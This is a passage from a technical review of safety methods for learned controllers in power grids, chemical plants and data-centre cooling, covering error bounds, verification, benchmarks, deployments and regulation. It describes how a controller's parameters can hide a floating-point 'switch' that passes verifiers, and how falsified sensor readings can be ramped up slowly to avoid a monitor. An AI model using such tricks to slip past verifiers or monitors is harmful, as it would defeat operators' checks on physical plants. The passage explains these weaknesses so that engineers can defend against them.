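With 99 past runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest score. The rule requires no knowledge of the network or the error distribution, only that the scores be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take each rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 percent chance of being at most C. The bound covers a whole run, whereas the Gaussian-process ranges of Fisac and colleagues hold at a single state. For a failure probability of one in a billion, however, the rule gives no finite bound with fewer than about a billion runs, a limit it shares with ordinary testing.

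Feedback breaks the assumption of exchangeability, because an error bound that holds under one policy can be used to justify a new policy under which it fails. Suppose engineers who don't know that the growth factor is 1.3 collect their runs under a cautious policy that keeps |x| within 0.5. The model's error at each step is 0.1x + w, which is at most 0.25 in these runs. Using W = 0.25 as the disturbance bound gives a safe set of |x| ≤ 3.75. A learned policy that uses this whole set can reach x = 3.75, where the error can be as large as 0.575. The state can then pass 5 on the third step despite full braking.

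*Conformal robustness*, a method from *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025), builds such a bound into the controller's safety conditions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method's guarantee can fail in this way. In its example, the original controller is always safe, but adding a safety filter that uses the error bound from that controller's runs makes every run unsafe. The example is extreme because the model has the actuator's direction wrong, so extra caution pushes the plant towards danger.

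Their remedy is to change the policy in steps, collect new runs after each one, and add an allowance for how much the next change could raise the error. Suppose the operator of the valve begins with W = 0.6, which gives a safe set of |x| ≤ 2. The largest error in that set is 0.4. Switching directly to W = 0.4 would enlarge the set to |x| ≤ 3, which the real plant can't sustain. Each reduction of 0.1 in W enlarges the set by 0.5 and so raises the largest error by 0.05. The new bound therefore has to satisfy

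W ≥ 0.4 + 0.5 (0.6 − W), which gives W ≥ 0.467.

With W = 0.467, the safe set is |x| ≤ 2.67, which matches the real plant's limit exactly. The match is exact because the error in this example is proportional to x. For other plants, the engineer needs a bound on how sensitive the error is to a change of policy, and the bound Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive grows exponentially with the length of a run.

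The new runs also take a long time to collect. The 95 percent in the basic rule is an average over all the sets of past runs that the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives less. To be 99 percent confident of having 95 percent coverage, the engineer needs at least 922 runs, according to the formula in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. If a run lasts an hour, collecting that many takes 38 days of operation after every policy update.

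Plants also change without any update, as pumps wear and demand shifts with the seasons. One reply is to adjust the bound continually. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) gives the usual rule:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ (α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate the algorithm currently aims for, and errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next bound, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Over a long period, the average miss rate approaches 5 percent even if conditions change, but the misses may be concentrated in a short period. If a thousand steps included only fifty misses, all in a row after a pump started to fail, the average would still be 5 percent. An earlier paper by Mirzaeedodangeh's group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via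 Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), counts such time-averaged guarantees among the weaknesses of existing methods.

Another approach is to give more weight to past runs that resemble present conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to compute in practice, particularly for data with many dimensions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) instead widens the error bound to allow for a limited change in conditions, and uses it in a monitor that checks forecasts against safety limits. If the forecast for a line's voltage is 0.97 and the error bound is 0.03, the voltage could fall to 0.94, below its limit of 0.95, so the monitor triggers a safety override before any violation occurs. The engineer must still decide how large a change in conditions to allow for.

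### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A policy that sets the valve to −1 whenever x is positive and to +1 whenever x is negative will keep the state within |x| ≤ 4 forever if the model is right, and a verifier could prove this easily. But once the state is close to zero, the policy also moves the valve from one end to the other at about two steps in three. With one decision a second, a valve built for a million full strokes would wear out in less than three weeks. The proof doesn't cover wear because the specification limits only x.

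A formula can also permit something its author never intended. To tolerate short dips, the earlier voltage example required only that the voltage be within its limits at some point in every two seconds. A voltage that is zero nearly all the time but briefly reaches its normal value once every two seconds meets that requirement.

*Hazard analysis* is the standard way to find missing requirements. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team of engineers and operators goes through the plant part by part and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Applying "more" to valve movement leads the team to consider wear. In systems-theoretic process analysis, the team starts from the controller's actions and asks when each would be dangerous if it came too early or too late, lasted too long or didn't happen. The team can then turn each hazard into a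 constraint for a verifier or filter to check. A limit on how far the valve may move per step would rule out the policy above. It would also shrink the safe set, because the valve could no longer reach full braking at once.

The number of combinations limits how thorough a team can be. Fifty possible deviations form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 100 hours of meetings and the groups of three more than 1,600. Teams therefore rely on experience to choose what to discuss, and that experience comes largely from plants that people or conventional controllers ran. A learned policy may operate the plant in a way nobody has seen before. Some hazards are also hard to express in the model's variables, such as the risk that operators stop paying attention because they almost never have to intervene.

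Hazard analysis is still the best available way to identify safety requirements, since a verifier only checks the ones it is given. But no method can show that the resulting list is complete. Jin's talk *Robustness → Antifragility* therefore classes robust control and pre-deployment verification as methods for anticipated risks, and argues that unexpected risks call for detection and adaptation while the system runs.

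### Rounding in the deployed network

Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. Take

s = (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216.

Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 should give 1. A computer using the common 32-bit floating-point format gets 0, because the format cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. The same computer gets 1 if it subtracts before adding, or if it uses 64 bits.

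Someone who controls a network's parameters can use this as a hidden switch. Suppose the valve's policy is

u = −0.7x + 3(1 − s).

In exact arithmetic the second term is zero, which leaves the safe policy u = −0.7x from the previous section. On a 32-bit controller that adds first, the second term is 3, and the state starts at 0 and passes 5 on the fifth step, even without any disturbance. A verifier that computes s with 64 bits would approve this policy.

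Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested whether real verifiers have this weakness. They built adversarial networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, even though the verifier itself has to round, and practically sound if its bounds contain the output that the deployed computer produces, which can vary from run to run. They prove that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, don't guarantee practical soundness.

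Rounding can also produce false proofs without a hidden switch. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), efficiently found inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives the most useful evidence on how much this matters for honestly trained networks. He examined a verifier that certifies that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer. It uses exact arithmetic, and its code has been formally proved correct. For three normally trained image classifiers, he searched for altered images within the usual limits that contradicted these proofs and found none. Contradictions appeared only for changes of about two millionths or less.

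Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and subtracted its effect in the last layer. This does not affect the exact proof but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but for 24 of the 9,549 images that the verifier certified, there was now another image within the usual limits that contradicted the certificate.

His proposed remedy calculates how far rounding can shift the network's outputs and certifies an answer only if its lead over the alternatives is large enough to withstand that shift too. The table shows the false proofs he found in the altered networks and the remedy's drawbacks on the normal ones.

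| Images | False proofs found in the altered network | Images classified correctly with a proof, exact arithmetic | The same, allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 24 (0.25%) | 95.40% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 204 (2.5%) | 79.54% | 79.08% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 370 (7.9%) | 35.95% | 27.52% |

The method rejected every proof that the search had contradicted, and each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds. It could certify nothing for the altered networks, which is correct given their large rounding errors. It doesn't yet cover hardware-specific routines or operations that a processor merges into one step. Most competition tools lack this protection. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

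Another remedy is to verify the program that will run on the plant's computer instead of a mathematical description of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network C code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11 percent of them, wrong on 3 percent and undecided on the rest. Only CBMC solved any of the 296 cases taken from reinforcement learning, and it solved 80. Elsewhere in the benchmark, CBMC reported 121 errors that didn't exist. Another tool, PeSCo, made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe.

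For small controllers, it may be easier to avoid floating-point numbers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no number grows too large to store. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, describes a verifier that models a network's computation on an integer-only processor bit by bit. Rounding the parameters to integers changes the policy slightly, so the engineer has to verify the rounded network rather than the original.

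Rounding is probably the least serious gap in this section if nobody has tampered with the parameters. Near x = 4, a 32-bit number is accurate to within a millionth, so shrinking the safe set by a thousandth would normally absorb the error, but such a margin does not protect against a deliberate switch.

### False readings and altered software

A safety filter acts on the state that its sensors report. Suppose the valve system is at x = 3.5 and an attacker makes the sensor read 2.5. The filter then allows any action up to 0.8, because 1.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 + 0.2 is exactly 4, the limit. If the learned policy proposes 0.8, the true next state can be 5.2, which violates the limit.

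A monitor would notice a sudden jump of 1 in the reading, but an attacker can avoid the alarm by building up the error gradually. If the real disturbance happens to be zero, an error of 0.2 at the first step looks like an ordinary disturbance. Because the plant's growth factor is 1.2, an error of b can then grow to 1.2b + 0.2 at the next step without leaving the range that the monitor expects. The error can be 0.2, 0.44, 0.73 and then 1.07, so after four steps it is large enough for the attack above.

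The best defence is a second sensor of a different type on a separate connection, so that an attacker has to falsify both consistently. Statistical detectors can help where extra sensors are impractical. In Jin's own tests, a transformer combined with several simple classifiers detected about 85 percent of previously unseen attacks in data from industrial control systems. A detector's usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. One that checks every minute and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of checks would interrupt operators about 14 times a day.

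Altered software is easier to detect. The engineer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified network, and the controller won't start if the installed file's fingerprint differs. This shows that the file is the one the verifier approved, but it doesn't rule out malicious behaviour built in before approval. Szász and colleagues showed that the same file can also behave differently on another computer. The approval must therefore specify the processor, the compiler and the numerical libraries as well as the network, and a routine library update can invalidate it.

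### Updates after certification

A new version of the policy needs a new proof, but some of the old one may still be useful. With u = −0.7x, every state in |x| ≤ 1 leads to a next state within ±0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.3. Any new policy whose action differs from the old one's by at most 0.3 throughout that set will also keep the state within ±1. The verifier then only has to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, using *differential verification*. Murray notes that existing methods of this kind, which compare a network with a smaller or lower-precision version of itself, assume exact arithmetic for both.

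Each updated network has to be compared with the one originally proved safe, rather than with its predecessor, because ten updates that each change the action by 0.05 can add up to a change of 0.5. The shortcut also requires the original proof to leave a safety margin. On the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 4, full braking is the only safe action at the edge, so even slightly weaker braking there fails.

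If the shortcut doesn't apply, a verifier can reuse the cases it split the old problem into, though a large update may make most of them useless. In the quadrotor benchmark, a full proof took from under a minute to about an hour. Either time would be acceptable for a monthly update, but not for a policy that keeps learning while it controls the plant.

A safety filter avoids most of this work, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which network proposes the actions. Engineers can replace the network as often as they like, but they have to recompute the filter's safe set whenever the plant changes. For example, if wear reduces the valve's maximum action from 1 to 0.9, the largest safe set shrinks from |x| ≤ 4 to |x| ≤ 3.5.

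## What has been shown on power grids, plants and cooling systems?

Learned controllers have run a distillation column in a Japanese chemical plant and the cooling of several Google data centres without a person approving each action. The grid studies below all took place in simulators, where the controller acts on a model and a failure has no real consequences. In a supervised trial, the controller proposes actions for a real plant and people decide whether to carry them out. In autonomous operation, its commands go straight to the equipment.

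### Rerouting power on a grid

Electricity spreads over every available path, not just a route that an operator picks. More of it takes the paths with lower impedance, which is a line's opposition to the current. Suppose a power station sends 120 megawatts to a town over a short line and a long one with twice the impedance. The short line carries 80 megawatts and the long one 40. If the short line can safely carry only 70, it overheats, even though the long one could carry 130.

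An operator could pay this station to produce less and another to produce more, which is called redispatch, but switching is much cheaper. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars, and each simulated substation has two. If the power station has two equal generators, the operator can connect one generator and the short line to the first bar, and the other generator and the long line to the second. Each line then carries 60 megawatts, which removes the overload. But the split also makes the grid more fragile. Before it, the long line could have carried all 120 megawatts if the short one had failed. Afterward, the same failure cuts off half the supply.

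The number of possible arrangements of a substation grows exponentially with its number of connections. According to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a substation with four lines, two generators and one customer has 55 arrangements, and some substations in the paper's larger grids have more than 65,000. Operators choose among them by hand, drawing on past practice, because no known method finds the best arrangement for a large grid in a reasonable time.

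### The RL2Grid benchmark

Marchesini and colleagues built the RL2Grid benchmark with transmission operators in France, Germany and Britain, using Grid2Op, a simulator developed by the French operator RTE. The controller has to keep a grid running for a month, making a decision at each five-minute step. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it. Its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run ends when supply falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated. The survival rate is the share of the month that the grid lasts.

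The table shows average survival rates for PPO, the general-purpose algorithm from the earlier robot tests, alone and with each of two rules taken from human operators. The first rule forbids any action while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. The second restores the grid's original layout during such periods.

| Grid | Lines | Simulated events | PPO alone | With the "do nothing" rule | With the "restore" rule |
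|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 20 | Maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations | 59 | Maintenance, random outages | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations | 186 | Maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with batteries | 186 | Maintenance, random outages | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, a rule for when the controller should take no action nearly eliminated failures. On the larger grids, the average run ended within nine days under every rule, and the two other algorithms tested beat this by at most one percentage point. These were also the easiest versions of the tasks, in which the controller chose from 50 switching actions that the team had preselected in simulations for keeping the grid running. With redispatch instead of switching, no algorithm kept any grid running for more than a quarter of the month.

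Marchesini and colleagues also tested explicit safety constraints, using the Lagrangian version of PPO on the 14-substation grid. One constraint prohibited unmet demand and isolated areas, and the other capped total overloading. The constrained controllers ran the grid poorly and still frequently exceeded their limits. Their overloads were more severe than those of controllers trained without constraints. The team suspects that the constraints made it hard for the algorithm to learn to run the grid at all. The result comes from one algorithm on one small grid, but it is consistent with the robot experiments, in which writing a limit into training often failed to enforce it.

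The survival rates don't predict performance on a real grid. Each training run stopped after 48 hours of computing, and longer training might have helped. The simulator also disconnects overloaded lines automatically, which doesn't fully represent how operators would try to relieve a line before losing it. In other ways, the real task is harder. The demand data are synthetic, and real transmission grids have hundreds to thousands of buses, the electrical nodes that switching joins and separates. Operators must keep the grid able to withstand the loss of any single component, whereas the simulator disconnects lines at random. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future versions test every such loss or use an opponent that targets the controller's weaknesses.

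One way to handle a large grid is to split it among several learning controllers. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a companion benchmark on the same simulator, does this for both switching and redispatch, and current methods struggle on it too.

### A shield that simulates each action

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) puts a shield between the policy and the simulated grid. The policy can either do nothing or disconnect one line. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead, and if any line would exceed 98 percent of its capacity, it replaces the action with "do nothing".

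In the main test, a line failed at the start of each run on the 14-substation grid. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours at five minutes a step. The table gives averages over 20 runs. A peak loading above 1 means some line exceeded its capacity.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
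| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The ordinary policy lasted 164 steps on average without the forced outage, so losing one line cut its survival time by more than two thirds. The shield recovered most of the lost steps. Malik describes the shield as enforcing safety whatever the policy does, but an average peak loading of 1.14 contradicts this. A shield can block a harmful switching action, but it can't undo an outage that has already overloaded a line. Doing nothing then leaves the overload in place, so the shield has the problem described earlier of a filter with no safe action left.

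The two-level policy, which first picks a goal for the grid's layout, did best. The shield blocked only one of its actions in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy itself. An outage test of the two-level policy without the shield would have settled the question, but Malik does not report one.

Malik then moved the trained controllers to a larger grid without retraining. The two-level policy with a shield survived all 200 steps at a peak loading of 0.87, and the ordinary policy without a shield did the same at 0.88. Malik did not compare them with a controller that never acts, so the test may have been easy. The grid's size is also unclear. The preprint lists 118 buses, but the 59 lines and 37 loads match the 36-substation grid in RL2Grid. The text still includes a reminder to replace placeholder figures, so its numbers deserve little weight until someone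 reproduces them.

In these tests, the shield's predictions came from the same simulator that then produced the outcome, which is the most favourable case. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable model in place of the simulator, and that looking one step ahead can miss overloads that develop slowly.

### A learned estimate of overload risk

Simulating every possible action takes too long when there are tens of thousands. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, train a neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after each action. Their controller does nothing until a line's loading passes a danger threshold. It then keeps the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predicted loading R(a) and adjusts the policy's score ℓ(a) for each:

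adjusted score = ℓ(a) − (β/τ) R(a).

The ratio β/τ sets the weight given to predicted risk. Suppose it is 10, and the policy gives action A a score of 1.0 and action B a score of 0.5. The policy alone would choose A with a probability of 62 percent. If the predicted loading is 1.05 for A and 0.95 for B, the adjusted scores are −9.5 and −9.0, and the controller chooses B with a probability of 62 percent. The risk estimate makes the controller prefer B but does not act as a safety constraint, because the controller still picks A 38 percent of the time even though A is predicted to overload a line.

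Dogoulis and Cordy tested the method on five unseen weeks per grid, each with 2,017 steps, against plain PPO and the strongest baseline available. On the two smaller grids, that baseline simulated every action one step ahead. On the largest, it was LJN, a specialised controller adapted from a competition winner.

| Substations | Possible actions | Steps survived, PPO | Steps survived, new method | Reward as a share of the rival's |
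|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 209 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 100% |
| 36 | 66,978 | 1,391 | 1,774 | 95% |
| 118 | 73,357 | 113 | 435 | 62% |

The largest grid includes an opponent that can disconnect up to three lines at a time. Out of seven days, the new method lasted a day and a half on average and LJN two and a half. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of this gap to limiting their method to one switching action at a time, although the rules allow several. Both controllers could only switch, while a real control room could also redispatch generation.

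The new method took 32 milliseconds per decision on that grid, and LJN took 81. Both are fast enough when decisions are five minutes apart, so the longer survival matters far more in operation than the speed. Even the perfect score on the smallest grid is limited evidence, because five weeks without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a controller that fails in 45 percent of weeks.

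### Falsified measurements

Other studies alter the controller's measurements instead of the grid itself. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, changed the measurements by at most about 5 percent in a simulated voltage-control task. On a test grid with 39 buses, the penalty for energy losses, overloads and voltage violations rose to more than five times its normal level for both learned controllers. It rose to 1.7 times its normal level for a conventional controller that optimised over a simplified model of the grid. On a six-bus grid, manipulated inputs led a learned controller to charge a battery at peak demand, and a line stayed overloaded for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test.

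On the larger grid, random measurement errors did much less damage than adversarial ones of the same size, so a test with ordinary sensor noise would have missed most of the weakness. In a line-switching task, manipulated measurements cut average survival from 18 steps to 5, although survival varied so widely between runs that these averages are rough. Chen and colleagues point out that the same tests can also represent the worst possible measurement error without an attacker.

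Newer work has made such tests more systematic. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) includes an opponent that acts repeatedly against the controller, to model cyberattacks in particular. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measures how much various disturbing agents degrade the performance of an existing controller for the 14-substation grid. The length of the controller's runs varied significantly between disturbing agents, which is a reason to test with several. The study also maps which parts of the grid are most vulnerable, so an operator would know where a second sensor would help most.

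Attacks on building controllers can also affect the grid. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examines a simulated controller of a building's battery and treats the harm as a change in the load the grid has to supply. One building has little effect on a grid, but if 10,000 buildings ran the same policy and each drew an extra 5 kilowatts at the same moment, demand would jump by 50 megawatts.

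### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest record of autonomous operation comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR ran the plant until ENEOS Materials took over the business in 2022. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not worked, partly because rain and snow disturbed the column.

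Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that supplied the controller, describes how the two firms introduced it. They trained a reinforcement learning policy on a simulated plant, then compared its proposals with past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Those data covered only states that human operators had produced. For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's proposals and manually entered the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. This stage showed how the plant responded to the accepted proposals, but not how it would have responded to the rejected ones.

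Autonomous control began with a field test from 17 January to 21 February 2022, in which the policy set both valves for 840 hours with no manual takeover and no substandard product. The policy had to stay within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms remained active, as did its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous operations. Operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall that some operators phoned a manager during the test to ask whether they should switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The staff say the working range for the liquid level is 5 percent either side of the target, and they would like to narrow it to 2 percent.

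Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller and reported stable operation through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. The column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the model had caused no problems.

If the column ran continuously for those four years, it ran for about 35,000 hours. If the hours are treated as independent, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate for a record this long without a failure below about one in 12,000 hours. The record is good evidence for the controller's economics, but the bound is still more than 80,000 times the one-in-a-billion baseline. The bound also applies to the policy and the plant's other safeguards together.

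All of these figures come from Yokogawa or its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. The accounts also differ on a point that matters for safety. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as evidence of robustness. It later reported that a new, more stable version started up after that shutdown, in April 2022. Both can be true if the old model would have worked but the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, the year of stable operation that followed doesn't show how well the old model could cope with a changed plant, because the new version was running.

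### Data centres and commercial buildings

From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. This saved around 40 percent of the cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The staff found the recommendations useful but laborious to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's replacement, which controls the cooling directly under operator supervision.

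Every five minutes, neural networks read thousands of sensors and predict the energy use and temperatures that different actions would produce. The system discards actions whose outcome it cannot predict with confidence, then picks the most efficient of those that satisfy a list of safety constraints the operators wrote. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen action against a second list before applying it. If the system violates a constraint anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also return to conventional rules at any time.

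Google limited the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, accepting smaller savings as a result. The savings were 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later. Google measured them itself against the data centres' past performance, a comparison that can't fully separate the controller's effect from changes in equipment or workload.

It is also uncertain whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as such because no public primary source rules out predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of each action and an optimiser picks the best. Gamble and Gao's description fits predictive control with a learned model. Predictive control may have a safety advantage, since engineers can compare each forecast with what happens next.

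The survey instead counts a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies. In live experiments at two commercial buildings, their reinforcement learning controller cut energy use by about 9 and 13 percent, as Luo and colleagues report in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The experiments compared the controller with the existing control live, which is a better design than a comparison with past years, but the companies involved again measured the savings themselves. The survey describes the result as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Research on cooling has since produced more elaborate methods, including some that correct a policy's unsafe actions before they take effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind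 these methods.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers were running the acid gas removal unit of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Such a unit uses an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. This process is more hazardous than cooling a building, and the controllers act on its core. The company introduced them in three phases, after training and evaluation on a simulator, and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions.

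In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. The evaluation was still under way when these figures were announced, and the announcement is the only evidence for them.

| Autonomous deployment | Reported duration | Permitted actions | Fallback | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 35-day test, then more than four years | Two valves, within unpublished limits | Conventional control, plant interlocks | Yokogawa and the plant's owner |
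| Google cooling | Nine months of published results | Cooling settings in a narrowed range | Neutral state, on-site rules | Google |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not stated | Gas removal unit, limits not stated | Existing plant safety functions | Yokogawa and Aramco |

### Which of the three recommended parts they used

Explicit constraints are the only one of the three parts that all the industrial deployments clearly used. The limits were outside the learned policy or in existing equipment. The ENEOS manager said the key principle was that the learned model "was never the only safety barrier". On the simulated grids, Malik's shield applied a limit while the grid was running, RL2Grid's constrained tests imposed limits through training, and Dogoulis and Cordy's controller merely prefers actions with a low predicted overload.

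Active searches for failures appear mostly in the grid research. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging measurements, and Peter and Korkali's opponent attacks the controller repeatedly. Yokogawa's engineers reviewed how their policy would have handled past problems, which is useful, but neither Yokogawa nor Google describes an automated search for new ones.

None of the industrial accounts describes a worst-case analysis of the learned controller. Google's narrowed range and rejection of uncertain actions are cautious, but they don't establish what happens under the worst disturbance. Interlocks and emergency shutdown systems normally come out of a conventional hazard analysis, so at Yokkaichi and Fadhili the worst-case analysis may have been done before anyone considered adding a neural network. Relying on those systems suits plants that operators can safely shut down, but operators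 can't safely shut down a transmission grid.

Google, Yokogawa and the two grid studies from 2026 report no formal proof that the closed loop stays safe. The commercial cooling trials came closest to a guarantee. According to the survey, their controller's design could guarantee that its actions stayed within limits, but the controller could only predict whether future sensor readings would. Google's system reads thousands of sensors, so a proof for it would have to cover far more than the 12 state variables of the largest loop that the competition tools have proved safe.

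## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Regulators mostly want tests, a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned part, people who can step in, and records for an inspector. The rules and standards below differ in which of these they require and in whether they are mandatory. None of them would have obliged Google or Yokogawa to produce a formal proof for their learned controllers.

### The December 2025 principles

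The most direct advice for plant operators is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The principles are voluntary.

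The agencies advise that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because these models can fabricate data. A small network that sets a valve doesn't fabricate data in this way, so that reason doesn't directly apply to it. But the agencies also warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. It is unclear whether they would extend their stronger advice about LLMs to a reinforcement learning policy.

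CISA and its partners also want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before staff notice them. Keeping a human in the loop is practical for a distillation column whose valves need adjusting every 15 minutes, but impossible for a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, where people can only set the limits and watch. They also warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, so staff may become less able to take over the longer the controller works well.

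The agencies say testing should start on dedicated test equipment, then move to realistic systems outside production, and only then reach the plant. They don't specify how many tests to run or what failure rate is acceptable. They mention adversarial inputs and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) as part of cybersecurity, not as ways to find ordinary disturbances that make the controller fail.

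The advice on fallbacks is more concrete. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional or manual control, and add the AI's new ways of failing to their existing safety procedures. NSA's (2025) summary describes fail-safe mechanisms as a way to limit worst-case scenarios. This kind of fallback is close to the Simplex design, which has a verified backup. The principles do not explain how to choose the thresholds, which requires worst-case analysis, as the valve example showed.

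The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. This suits a system that only gives advice, but an autonomous controller has to send commands in. An operator who followed the preference strictly would need staff to review the system's proposals and enter them by hand, much as staff at Yokkaichi did for the first six months.

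### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law and places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure among these uses, and the Act's Annex III names the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review confirms that the postponement covers critical infrastructure.

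A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator who retrains a policy every month would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change, but the recital that explains the exemption doesn't cover retraining.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this. It also requires measures against manipulated training data and adversarial inputs. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the supplier defined beforehand, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it safely. The Act sets no failure rate and doesn't mention formal proof.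 Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and their delay is one reason for the postponement.

Suppliers of infrastructure controllers check their own compliance. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only use in Annex III that involves outside assessors. A national authority can demand the supplier's documentation, but no independent body has to examine the controller before it goes into service.

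Many learned controllers may not count as high-risk. The 2026 amendment narrows the term "safety component". A system now has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for performance optimisation or automation. The Act's original recitals also describe safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without, such as water pressure monitors.

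The policy that keeps the town's water tank low to save electricity leaves little reserve if a main bursts, but its supplier could describe it as performance optimisation. An authority might still classify it as high-risk, since the 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers people or property. A learned safety filter added to stop the policy from running the tank too low would clearly have a safety function and could face the full set of duties. Under the more natural reading, then, a learned safeguard faces heavier duties than the learned controller it guards, which gives operators a reason to build the safeguard without machine learning.

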